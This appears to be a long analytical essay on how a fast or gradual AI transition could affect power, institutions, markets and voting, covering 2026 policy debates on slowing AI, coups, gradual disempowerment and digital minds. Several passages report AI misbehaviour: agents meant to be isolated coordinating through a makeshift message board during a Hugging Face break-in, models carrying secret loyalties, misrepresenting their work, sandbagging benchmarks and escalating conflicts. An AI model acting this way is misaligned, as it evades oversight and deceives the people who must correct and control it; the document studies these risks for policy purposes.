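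Trade gives competitors a reason to leave one another alone, especially when they need different things. Heylighen and Campbell give the example of lichens, in which an alga makes food from air and light and a fungus supplies what the alga cannot make. Systems with similar needs, such as AI systems that all need chips and electricity, compete much harder. People have different needs, such as food, but they also use land and energy, so they would be part of that competition to some extent. If one side became strong enough to take what it wanted with little effort or risk, it would have less reason to trade.

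Bostrom expects some singletons to lose a good deal to extra layers of bureaucracy, though a machine bureaucracy need not have the faults of a human one. Size also brings delays, because a signal takes about a tenth of a second to reach the far side of the Earth by optical fibre. In that time, a chip running at a billion cycles a second completes a hundred million cycles. The parts of a planet-wide machine mind would therefore do a great deal of thinking between messages, and it might work more like a close team than a single brain.

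A leader made of many copies would also have to keep them working toward the same goals. Copies can cooperate. Chan and colleagues report that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board during the break-in at Hugging Face. But copies that learn from different experiences may come to pursue different goals. One of Rainey's examples from biology is a cancer of dogs that began in one animal's cells and now passes from dog to dog as a lineage of its own. A singleton would need to find and stop such breakaways. Frequently merging the copies' memories would help, as would regularly replacing the copies from a trusted original, but each copy could then adapt less to its own circumstances.

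### Which speeds and technologies favour one mind

The size of a leader's advantage depends mainly on how strongly progress feeds back on itself and how long new methods stay secret.

| | Rivals copy methods within weeks | The leader keeps its methods secret for months |
|---|---|---|
| r well above 1 | Several AI systems far beyond people, perhaps a few times apart | One system tens of times ahead for a short period |
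| r near or below 1 | Many systems close together | Many systems, with the leader less than twice as good |

The top right-hand case is the most likely to end in conquest, but even then the leader would also need weapons that work within weeks and that defenders cannot block. Cyberattacks on poorly protected systems come closest to meeting both conditions. If victory needs new factories, robots or armies, slower rivals have time to copy the technology or join forces. Concentrated chip supplies make a single winner more likely, because a leader that controlled them could keep its rivals from running what they had copied.

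A slow transition could still produce a singleton by agreement. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and he thinks another catastrophe could build support for a stronger body. Surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI could make a world authority easier to run, while cryptography could make some centralised kinds of authority harder to form. If a singleton turned out badly, there would be no neighbouring state to overtake it, shelter its refugees or serve as a model for reform. With good enough surveillance, it might last indefinitely.

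## Institutions under a fast transition

Parliaments, courts, regulators and armies would have to restrain whoever gained a lead in AI, but their timetables do not get shorter when AI improves faster. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares these institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a day to greet another tree while an army cuts down the forest.

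### Rules that arrive late

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force in August 2024, about 40 months later. At the recent pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, software efficiency doubles about nine times in 40 months, so a developer then needs about one five-hundredth of the computing power to train an equally capable model. Progress in those years was probably slower. At the threefold yearly gain that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites, the developer would need about one-fortieth of the computing power.

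The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add some after ChatGPT appeared 19 months later. The final law presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. After nine more doublings of training efficiency, an equally capable model would take about 2 × 10^22 operations and fall below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but if AI took over the research, nine doublings would take only 27 months at r = 1.2 and 15 months at r = 2.

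American states have set much shorter deadlines for reporting accidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The table counts how many times software would double within each period.

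| Period | Doublings at 4.5 months each | Doublings at ten times that pace |
|---|---|---|
| New York's reporting deadline, 72 hours | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| California's reporting deadline, 15 days | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| New York's act, from signature to force, about 12 months | 2.7 | 27 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to force, about 40 months | 8.9 | 89 |

At today's pace of software progress, the 12 days between New York's and California's reporting deadlines hardly matter. At ten times that pace, software would improve by about 16 percent before New York's deadline and by more than 100 percent before California's. But reporting an incident is only the first step in responding to it. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, METR published its investigation on 26 August, and the White House announced an agreement with AI companies on safety controls on 29 September.

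An intelligence explosion could go unreported under either deadline, because companies use their best models internally before anyone else sees them. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside the company or do not specify which figures to report. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). That may help, but a yearly audit is slow if AI progress is accelerating.

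### A century of change in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

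A fast transition causes trouble for institutions when technology speeds up and people do not. If everything sped up equally, including people, the same history would happen in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century, with all its inventions, in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Procedures also have fixed lengths. American regulators must announce an advisory meeting at least 15 days ahead, which may be one reason the meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results.

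The comparison probably exaggerates the pressure in some areas. If factories, laboratories and power lines hold technology back, governments will have more time to think about anything that has to be built. They will have much less time to think about cyberattacks, persuasion and AI itself, which need little construction. Biology is an awkward case because AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while health workers have to vaccinate people one at a time.

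MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some hard problems can be left to later, more capable AI. For example, a drug candidate that people find by hand today will matter little if AI soon finds thousands. They give several reasons why waiting would not work for other problems.

Some dangers come before the AI that could deal with them. A group of people could use moderately capable AI to seize a country or a company, and would then control the superintelligence that everyone else had hoped to consult. AI that distorts public debate may also arrive before AI that can govern it.

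Other opportunities to shape institutions are available only for a limited time. Governments are settling norms for autonomous weapons now, and they expect to negotiate major agreements on outer space around 2027, sixty years after the last important treaty. Treaties take years to negotiate. Leadership also changes slowly, since politicians and chief executives usually serve for several years, and those in office when superintelligence arrives will decide how to use it.

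Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win the AI race. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of everything, so they could promise now to share. The winner would have no reason to make that promise afterwards, and the proposal's weak point is that it would also have little reason to keep one it had already made. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope AI will make it easier to bind parties to their commitments and check compliance, but the technology would have to be ready before the race was over.

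### Whether AI would speed up the institutions too

Governments will have AI as well, and it can draft bills, compare them with existing law, summarise thousands of consultation responses and estimate the cost of each option. It can also help governments predict events. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, in September 2026, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

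As in AI research, the steps that remain slow limit these gains. If drafting and analysis took ten of the EU AI Act's 40 months (an invented split), making them instant would still leave 30 months of negotiation and voting, or almost seven doublings at today's pace.

Much of the remaining work of institutions cannot be sped up without changing what it does. Elections happen every few years, and monthly elections would not give voters time to see the results of a government's decisions. A negotiator has to find out what the members of a party or union will accept, and the members may need to argue about it first. Trust in an AI adviser depends on its record, and one good week is little evidence of how it will perform in a crisis.

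Governments sometimes skip steps. In March 1933, during a run on the banks, the US Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act on the day it received the bill. But Treasury officials had prepared much of the bill under the previous president, and people trusted the new president enough to put their money back when the banks reopened. So a legislature can act in hours if the bill is already drafted and the public already trusts its leaders, and AI would mostly help with the drafting.

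Leaders could also let AI make the decisions, which would remove the delay but also the human check that the institution was there to provide. *AI as Strategist* (2026) describes experiments that suggest AI agents could trade dozens of strategic moves a day, and that their exchanges could escalate even when the models recognise the risks. It warns that human decision-makers could become "helpless observers".

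### How speed concentrates power

Rulers depend on other people's cooperation. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament building, but officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could make such refusals matter much less. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey no one else. Somebody inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which the models might then build into their successors. Or a small group could keep the best AI for hacking, planning and weapons design to itself.

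A fast transition makes all three more dangerous. A short lead can become a large one if each advance speeds up the next strongly enough. Courts and voters would have time to object if civil servants were replaced over thirty years, but not if it happened within two. Once they were replaced, fewer people inside the government could refuse an order or warn anybody. Chan and colleagues add that checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly "out-think and out-execute" the rest. A group with secret access could use its advantage, for example, to target key decision-makers with persuasion, they write.

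One good objection is that robots in 2025 were still clumsy, so an AI-run ministry would for some time need human police to carry out its orders, although drones could do part of that work. Another is that open models, which anyone can download, spread power widely today. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that these models were only four months behind the best closed ones, though at ten times the present pace a four-month gap would be about nine doublings.

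Plotters would also have to trust their AI, which is risky because models still misrepresent their work and sometimes attack targets that nobody chose. Training models to refuse illegal orders would probably be the easiest protection. But whoever controls the training can remove it, whereas the plotters in Moscow could not retrain their officers. It is therefore important that outside auditors check models for hidden loyalties, and that several parties, including legislatures and courts, can use models as good as the government's.

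### Visibility, limits and preparation

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues published the best-known proposals for governments. The group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Because an intelligence explosion would outpace ordinary policymaking, they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

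They give priority to finding out what is happening. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide spending between staff and computing, and where AI takes part in important research decisions. Auditors could work inside the companies, as inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission do at power plants. The reports would also give economists better estimates of r.

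Governments could then limit further development by making it conditional on safety measures, capping how far capabilities may rise in a given period, preparing to shut down particular computing jobs, and requiring companies to run automated research on networks with no outside connection. Chan and colleagues concede that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except its favourite. Nobody knows how to set the cap. A limit on benchmark scores would encourage companies to train models to score low, and a limit on computing power would miss gains from better software.

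The last priority is to prepare society with emergency plans for loss of control over AI, job losses and conflict; better medical defences against engineered diseases; and rules that require governments' own AI to obey the law. Governments could also share incident reports with other states, develop ways to verify a future agreement, and state in advance what they would treat as a threat, so that a rival does not provoke them by accident.

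*AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) quotes the paper's warning that once an explosion starts, "the window for action may close". This warning applies more to the limits than to other measures, because a government can still learn from reports or repair hospitals during a fast transition, but it can hardly train a staff of auditors.

### Keeping options open

Researchers at the think tank RAND start from the fact that nobody knows how the transition will go. They set out seven strategies for the United States, each of which depends on something experts dispute (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*).

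| Strategy | What the United States would do | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead development and suppress rivals | One country can gain and keep a decisive lead |
| Co-development | Build superintelligence with others, including China, under shared control | People and AI can coexist, and rivals can cooperate |
| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, outside evaluation and recovery from accidents | People and AI can coexist |
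| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable worldwide halt above set thresholds | Rivals will accept restraint |
| Deterrence | Halt at home and stop foreign programmes, by force if necessary | Rivals' programmes can be stopped |
| Continuity of society | Build hardened, self-sufficient settlements | Prevention has failed and coexistence is impossible |
| Acceleration | Leave safety to markets and rapid trial and error | Restricting AI is more dangerous than building it |

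Because committing too early or too late closes off options, RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026) recommends that the government not commit to any strategy yet. Instead, the government would fund AI safety, monitor AI developers at home and abroad, modernise its security agencies, and help citizens and firms respond. Clark thinks current American policy mostly resembles acceleration and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts or brakes.

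This is sensible advice for a government that does not know which row of the table describes its situation, but some of the options conflict. Preparing to destroy foreign programmes makes a moratorium harder to negotiate. The bargains that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe also become unavailable as a winner emerges, so a government that waits for certainty will miss them.

### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

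On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face break-in suggested to him that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

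Dario Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits, which might require waivers from antitrust law, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

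Altman and Musk publicly agreed with the Anthropic chief's call for an AI slowdown, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Governments were less receptive. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* China's president, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

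In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial racing makes the risks worse but asked why the industry should police itself. Anthropic was then ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public, so a slowdown on terms it had written might have protected its position. This is a reason for governments to write the terms, but it does not show that the slowdown is a bad idea.

Verification is a harder problem. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. The New Indian Express observes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Evaluators can avoid this problem by working inside the data centre, but only where the owner lets them in.

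Two weeks after the "hoax" remark, Trump signed an accord with six AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company is to have technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside evaluator and a board committee that oversees the rest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no auditor and that there is no single testing method. The accord also does not limit speed.

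On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation on risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The limit would make companies wait before using a new model to help build later ones. He recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

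The length of the wait matters a lot if progress accelerates. A compulsory wait gives each round of improvement a minimum length, which by Ord's argument rules out infinite growth. With a 14-day wait, at most 26 generations of models a year could each help to build the next. If each doubled the quality of the software, quality would still rise about 67 million-fold. With a 90-day wait, there could be four generations and a 16-fold gain. The rule does not limit how much better each generation is than the last, so a company could partly make up for having fewer generations with larger improvements in each.

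Smith doubts any of this would achieve much. He argues on Noahpinion that slowing progress by half would move an explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, and that AI safety research would fall behind as soon as the explosion started. He thinks only a complete halt would prevent the explosion, and he does not believe countries could enforce one. His argument is weaker against a waiting period, which would still apply during the explosion, than against a slowdown that ends when the explosion begins, though he could reply that some country would refuse to wait. A five-year delay would also be significant for institutions, since the EU's AI Act took less than four years.

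In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It had not become law by early December. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) objects that the bill would cover systems already in use. A ban has to cover systems short of superintelligence, because enforcing it once superintelligence exists would be too late, but any list of early signs risks including ordinary products. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That targets the feedback loop more directly, but inspectors would have to decide how much help from AI counts as self-improvement at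 companies where AI already writes most of the code.

### What helps whether or not there is an explosion

A moratorium would do a lot of harm if no explosion was coming, because it would delay medicines and other benefits for nothing. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, makes the same point about going too slowly. Waiting periods would do less harm, and a government could write them into law now, to take effect only if a trigger was met, such as a measured doubling of the pace of progress.

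Other measures are useful however fast AI advances. Reporting rules and outside evaluators would have helped with the Hugging Face break-in, which involved no intelligence explosion. Vaccine factories and disease surveillance help against natural epidemics as well as engineered ones. Anthropic says its six-week delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which were worth fixing anyway. Legislators who have good AI tools and know how to use them can check a government's use of AI even if the technology changes slowly, and over decades that may matter just as much for keeping people in charge.

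*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) proposes making resilience, the ability to withstand shocks and recover, the main goal of policy because experts disagree about how fast the transition will be. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread over decades, also favour resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies the idea to military strategy. It suggests strengthening America's AI industry against attack, so that a rival has less to gain from striking first and the US government has less reason to panic about losing a race.

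Practice also takes little time. Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND ran seven two-hour games in which players, including former federal officials, had to respond to a Chinese influence campaign that exploited anger about AI and ended in attacks on AI infrastructure. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, the players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to act, and state officials could face the crisis first without a clear way to communicate with the federal government.

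## Institutions under a gradual merger of people and machines

People could lose control of their institutions over decades as managers, officials and voters hand one task after another to machines for sensible reasons. A court or an army can sometimes stop the plotters of a coup, but this process would have no plotters to stop. Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave this possibility its usual name in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument does not depend on a sudden jump in what AI can do or on an AI system that seeks power.

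### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, by voting, suing and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so even a ruler who can ignore the law has to worry about a general strike. A company needs workers and customers, and a song or a creed dies out unless people repeat it.

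Suppose machines slowly come to do people's work better and more cheaply. Companies that replace their staff undercut those that don't, so wages fall as a share of income, and people's spending falls with them. More demand then comes from companies buying chips, power and AI services from one another, and companies have less reason to make what people want. Managers also stop overruling AI advisers, because overruling a better adviser loses money.

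Governments also become less dependent on their citizens. In rich OECD countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions supply about half of public revenue, so a long general strike would soon leave the treasury short. If AI companies paid nine-tenths of all taxes, the same strike would hardly reduce revenue. Machines would also do the work of police and officials, who can now refuse an order. This could happen even under a well-meaning government. Such a government would find that AI drafts and applies laws more consistently than people do, and would rely on it more until few citizens or legislators could follow how it reached a decision.

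In culture, people mostly pass on ideas that please or help them. If AI writes much of what they read and provides some of their companionship, ideas can spread because they hold attention, even when they harm the reader.

Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that profit from automation lobby for more of it, and a government that depends on their taxes hesitates to refuse. People normally use one system to correct another, as when voters make the state restrain a monopoly or journalists expose government wrongdoing. That remedy weakens if all three systems drift together. A country that slowed down alone would also fall behind its rivals.

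### Whether influence outlasts usefulness

The argument depends on the claim that institutions serve people less well when they need them less. The usual evidence comes from rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income instead of taxes on their citizens' work. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic. Kuwait's government employs most working citizens and charges them no income tax. Its emir dissolved the elected parliament in May 2024.

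Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), however, followed countries over long periods, including the years before they had oil, and found that oil had not generally made them more authoritarian. Norway was already a settled democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. But Norwegians still pay high taxes and do nearly all the country's work, so their government needs them. Kuwait is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Its citizens have kept comfortable incomes but lost their parliament, though the country never had a secure democracy. No long-established democracy has yet had citizens whose work nobody needs.

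The history of voting is just as mixed. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men and many women in February 1918, during a war in which it needed them as soldiers and munitions workers. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without any such pressure.

People who trust law and ownership to last point to pensioners, who do no paid work but keep their savings and their votes. A whole population could likewise live on its investments while AI did the work. However, today's workers have reasons to protect pensioners, since they have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. The owners of a fully automated economy would have no comparable reason to protect everyone else. Ownership is also very uneven. The poorer half of American households hold about 2.5 percent of the country's wealth, so most people would depend on votes for a share of the income. It would be safer to spread ownership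 while wage earners can still bargain for it.

*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* defends "peaceful human disempowerment", in which people lose much of their relative wealth and authority but keep their legal rights and live alongside AI systems without violence. That might be no worse than being a citizen of a small country among large ones. The danger is that the AI systems would then decide whether people kept those rights. The law has often denied property to people who lacked the power to insist on it, as when English law for centuries gave most of a wife's property to her husband.

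Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in the scenario makes matters worse and that society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. People respond to what they believe is happening, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Jedlička therefore expects strikes, bans and countermovements well before machines can replace everyone, and uses "social singularity" to mean a social rupture caused by the expectation of advanced AI alone.

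The petition and the proposed ban on superintelligence in 2026 support this, because both came while most people still had their jobs. Resistance may not succeed, though. Employers facing strikes may automate faster, and governments facing unrest may buy more surveillance. Jedlička makes a good case that the path will not be smooth, but it could still end where Kulveit and colleagues expect.

### Firms and markets when bargaining is cheap

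The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using a market is costly. A buyer has to learn prices, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps it. A firm avoids some of these transaction costs by hiring people and telling them what to do. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do all of these market tasks at very little cost.

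Suppose a company pays $5,000 a month to do its bookkeeping in-house. An outside firm would charge $4,000, but finding it, agreeing terms and checking its work would cost another $1,500, so the company keeps its own bookkeeper. If AI agents cut that extra cost to $200, outsourcing becomes cheaper, at $4,200. Many such decisions would make firms smaller. But agents can also supervise staff, and if they cut the in-house cost to $4,000, the company would still do the work itself. Coase thought the telephone would make firms larger, because it made distant branches easier to manage. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) concludes only that the boundary between firm and market will move, which is probably as much as the theory can support.

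Estate agents, recruiters and platforms such as Airbnb exist largely because searching and bargaining are hard. Someone who buys a house once a decade deals with people who sell houses every week, and an AI agent that draws on millions of sales could remove that disadvantage. Fees should fall, because good human agents are scarce and often charge a percentage of the price, while software can be copied almost for free. They may fall less if AI agents bargain better with more computing power, since buyers and sellers would both pay for more of it to offset each other's advantage.

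Agents could also make better kinds of market practical. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a way to match, say, workers with employers so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. The method requires everyone to rank their options, which nobody can do for thousands of jobs, but an agent that knew a person's tastes could do it for them.

Much depends on whom the agent works for. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which serves one user across many sites, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to its visitors. The platform's agent may be better informed and easier to use, but it can steer buyers towards whatever the platform wants to sell. Choosing what to buy is one of the ways people influence the economy, so a platform's agent could weaken that influence without anyone noticing.

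Bargaining can also work less well when agents make it easy. If 100 people seek 100 jobs and each applies to five, an employer reads five applications on average. If agents apply everywhere, each employer gets 100, twenty times as many, though there are no more jobs to fill. Employers also can no longer tell from an application whether the applicant cares about that particular job. Websites could charge for each application or limit the number, which would discourage people from applying everywhere. Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, already lets site owners charge AI agents for visits.

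Sellers will adapt as well. Many economists expected the Internet to make prices converge, but it largely did not. A shop whose customers use comparison software has a reason to make its prices harder to compare, or to write its pages to influence the software. One person could also run thousands of fake customer accounts. Checking that each account belongs to a different human would help, but one such system scans people's irises, which many will not want.

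In such a market, regulators would have to decide who is liable when an agent makes a mistake. If an agent books a $3,000 trip for the wrong month, the fault might lie with a vague instruction, a badly built agent or a misleading website. Negligence rules make whoever was careless pay, while strict liability makes the company that supplied the agent pay regardless of fault, which protects users but may discourage useful products. A 2024 EU directive extends product liability to software and its updates. Regulators would also have to decide when platforms must admit outside agents, since a platform that is allowed to shut them out can force customers to use its own agent.

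Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh call the outcome "a design choice" in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025). That is true of the rules, but the firms with the most data will have a large influence on how they are designed.

### Coordination without a ruler

Heylighen hoped that a global brain would let society handle its problems without a ruler, much as volunteers correct Wikipedia and growers learn of a shortage from prices. In a drought, sensors could report falling reservoirs, prices could rise, and farmers, engineers and households could respond to one another without a ministry allocating every litre.

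This works best when people agree on what counts as an improvement. A network can show that a region needs another reservoir, but not which valley's residents should lose their homes. Even Wikipedia has administrators and an elected committee to settle disputes that editors cannot resolve themselves.

Critics of the idea fear surveillance and conformity. A system that coordinates people through the traces they leave needs to record many traces, and the police can read them too. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and perhaps 180,000 informers to watch 16 million people, or one watcher for every sixty. Software that reads everybody's messages removes the expense of human watchers, and also the chance that one of them will choose to look away.

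Heylighen's own mechanism includes pressure to conform, since he and Campbell relied on majorities pressing minorities into line to hold cooperative groups together. A network may need varied members because they specialise, but specialisation protects differences of skill, and a society with many professions could still permit only one opinion. Its collective judgement would also be worse, because people who all copy the same opinion make the same mistakes.

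### One person, one vote

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers what would happen if software minds had moral claims like those of people. It does not assume that today's systems have them. Software can be copied as fast as someone can pay for hardware. A thousand digital minds would outnumber humanity after 23 years if their number doubled every year, or after 23 months if it doubled every month. With equal votes, they would then control taxes and property.

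A basic income would have the same problem. Suppose a government divides $1 trillion among 100 million people, who get $10,000 each. If 900 million digital minds join the scheme, everyone gets $1,000, which might be enough to run a program but not to feed a person. If the government instead gave money where it did the most good, the digital minds might receive nearly all of it. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's illustrations, the energy that sustains one human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

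They argue that limits on copying need not be prejudice against machines. If people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, governments would restrict births or make parents post a bond. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would stop the richest candidate from winning with cloned voters, for instance by making the original and the copies share one vote. A natural extension is to add votes together when minds merge.

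| Rule | One person makes 999 copies | A thousand people merge |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind | 1,000 votes | 1 vote |
| Copies share a vote, mergers add votes | 1 vote in total | 1,000 votes |
| One vote per human body | 1 vote, and none for the copies | 1,000 votes while the bodies live |

Splitting one vote among a person's copies, and adding together the votes of people who merge, removes the incentive to copy or merge for political gain. But a copy that had lived its own life for thirty years would still have only a thousandth of a vote because its original made so many copies. A merged mind with 1,000 votes would cast them as a block, so anyone inside it who disagreed would lose the separate voice that voting exists to protect.

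Even a partial merger would undermine the secret ballot. Britain adopted secret voting in 1872, partly so that landlords and employers could not check how people had voted. A person whose thoughts are open to a spouse or employer cannot vote secretly, even if nobody sees the ballot.

Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get 0.01 percent. In an economy ten thousand times the size of today's, the human share would equal everything the world now produces. However, the majority could later cancel the arrangement. The two philosophers suggest creating mostly digital minds that live well and want to uphold it, but admit that designing minds to consent is morally doubtful. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, a reply to a later paper of theirs, calls their approach "too conservative, too anthropomorphic",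 arguing that ideas modelled on human rights will not survive an intelligence explosion. That may be right for minds that copy and merge many times a day, but in a gradual change legislators would start from existing rights.

### The case for a hivemind

In *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, Danaher and Petersen argue that people should not dismiss merging as a nightmare. They say merging can be partial and can unite people's aims and plans, their experiences, or both. At the extreme, separate people dissolve into the whole and no longer count morally as individuals. They think societies are already drifting toward merging through messaging and shared video, and that each further change, such as a grandmother watching a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes, could seem attractive.

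They give four reasons to welcome merging: it could bring greater intimacy, solve problems too large for one person, weaken selfishness, and give people a part in something that outlasts them. The selfishness argument is weak because merging removes selfishness only within the group, and a hivemind could be as selfish towards outsiders as any nation. The problem-solving argument supports close teamwork more than complete merger, since groups gain most from members who know different things and make different mistakes. The intimacy argument is stronger, though many people value closeness because it joins two people who remain distinct.

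The philosophers Christine Korsgaard and Tim Christie hold that individuality is more than a habit of thought, because each body has to settle on one course of action and human bodies are separate. Danaher and Petersen reply that both philosophers accept this as a fact about present technology, which could change. They also reject the comparison between a hivemind and communist states, which aimed for equality and not a single mind, and insist that nobody may force others to join. Force caused much of what went wrong in those states, but planners also lacked information that people had no safe way to give them, and a hivemind might have such information and still ignore it.

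### Responsibility, privacy and the right to leave

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara link their brains. Ana becomes angry with somebody, Ben works out how to injure them, and Cara's hand does it. Courts can already convict several people for one act when they share a purpose, and a US appeals court held in 1987 that a bank could be treated as knowing what its employees knew collectively, even if no single employee knew all of it. A court can fine a bank, but it cannot imprison a joint mind without also imprisoning any member who objected.

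The brain-to-brain link itself makes blame harder to assign. In the BrainNet experiment, the receiver saw a single flash and could ignore it, as with spoken advice. A richer link might pass on a desire that feels like the receiver's own. David Lyreskog, an ethicist who writes about such "hivemind" interfaces, warns that they could change what people mean by agency and responsibility. A log of every signal would help a court find where an intention began, but it would also be a complete record of three people's thoughts.

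Privacy inside the link is hard to protect by consent alone. A friend who tells Ana a secret has not agreed to tell Ben and Cara. If Ana commits a crime, prosecutors who cannot make her testify might call Ben, who remembers it. Legislators could extend to linked people the protections that some legal systems give to spouses. Danaher and Petersen imagine devices with encryption and detailed settings for who may send what. These controls would work for messages, but less well for shared moods, because people do not classify their moods before they have them.

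Danaher and Petersen want members to be free to withdraw while they are still individuals. They compare joining a merger that dissolves the self to voluntary euthanasia, which some people accept as a rational choice, and advise trying moderate forms first. This answers the objection that nobody can validly consent, but people can lose the freedom to leave even if no rule forbids leaving. A person may lose skills that others in the link supply, and cannot make the others forget what they have learned. Employers may come to hire only linked workers. The link may also create the wish to stay. One safeguard would be to disconnect everyone for some weeks at regular intervals and ask them to decide again, alone, whether to stay. A digital copy could leave only if somebody guaranteed it computing power to run on.

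### The dispute of November 2026

In late November, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about a much more immediate question, whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Axios reported on 25 November that rival executives were resisting a view, said to be common inside Anthropic, that humanity should hand over some decisions to such systems.

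The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* quotes both sides. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote on 22 November, without naming Anthropic, that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman, who also did not name Anthropic, said that if curing cancer means that "you are going to lose all agency and control", that is "a terrible sales pitch".

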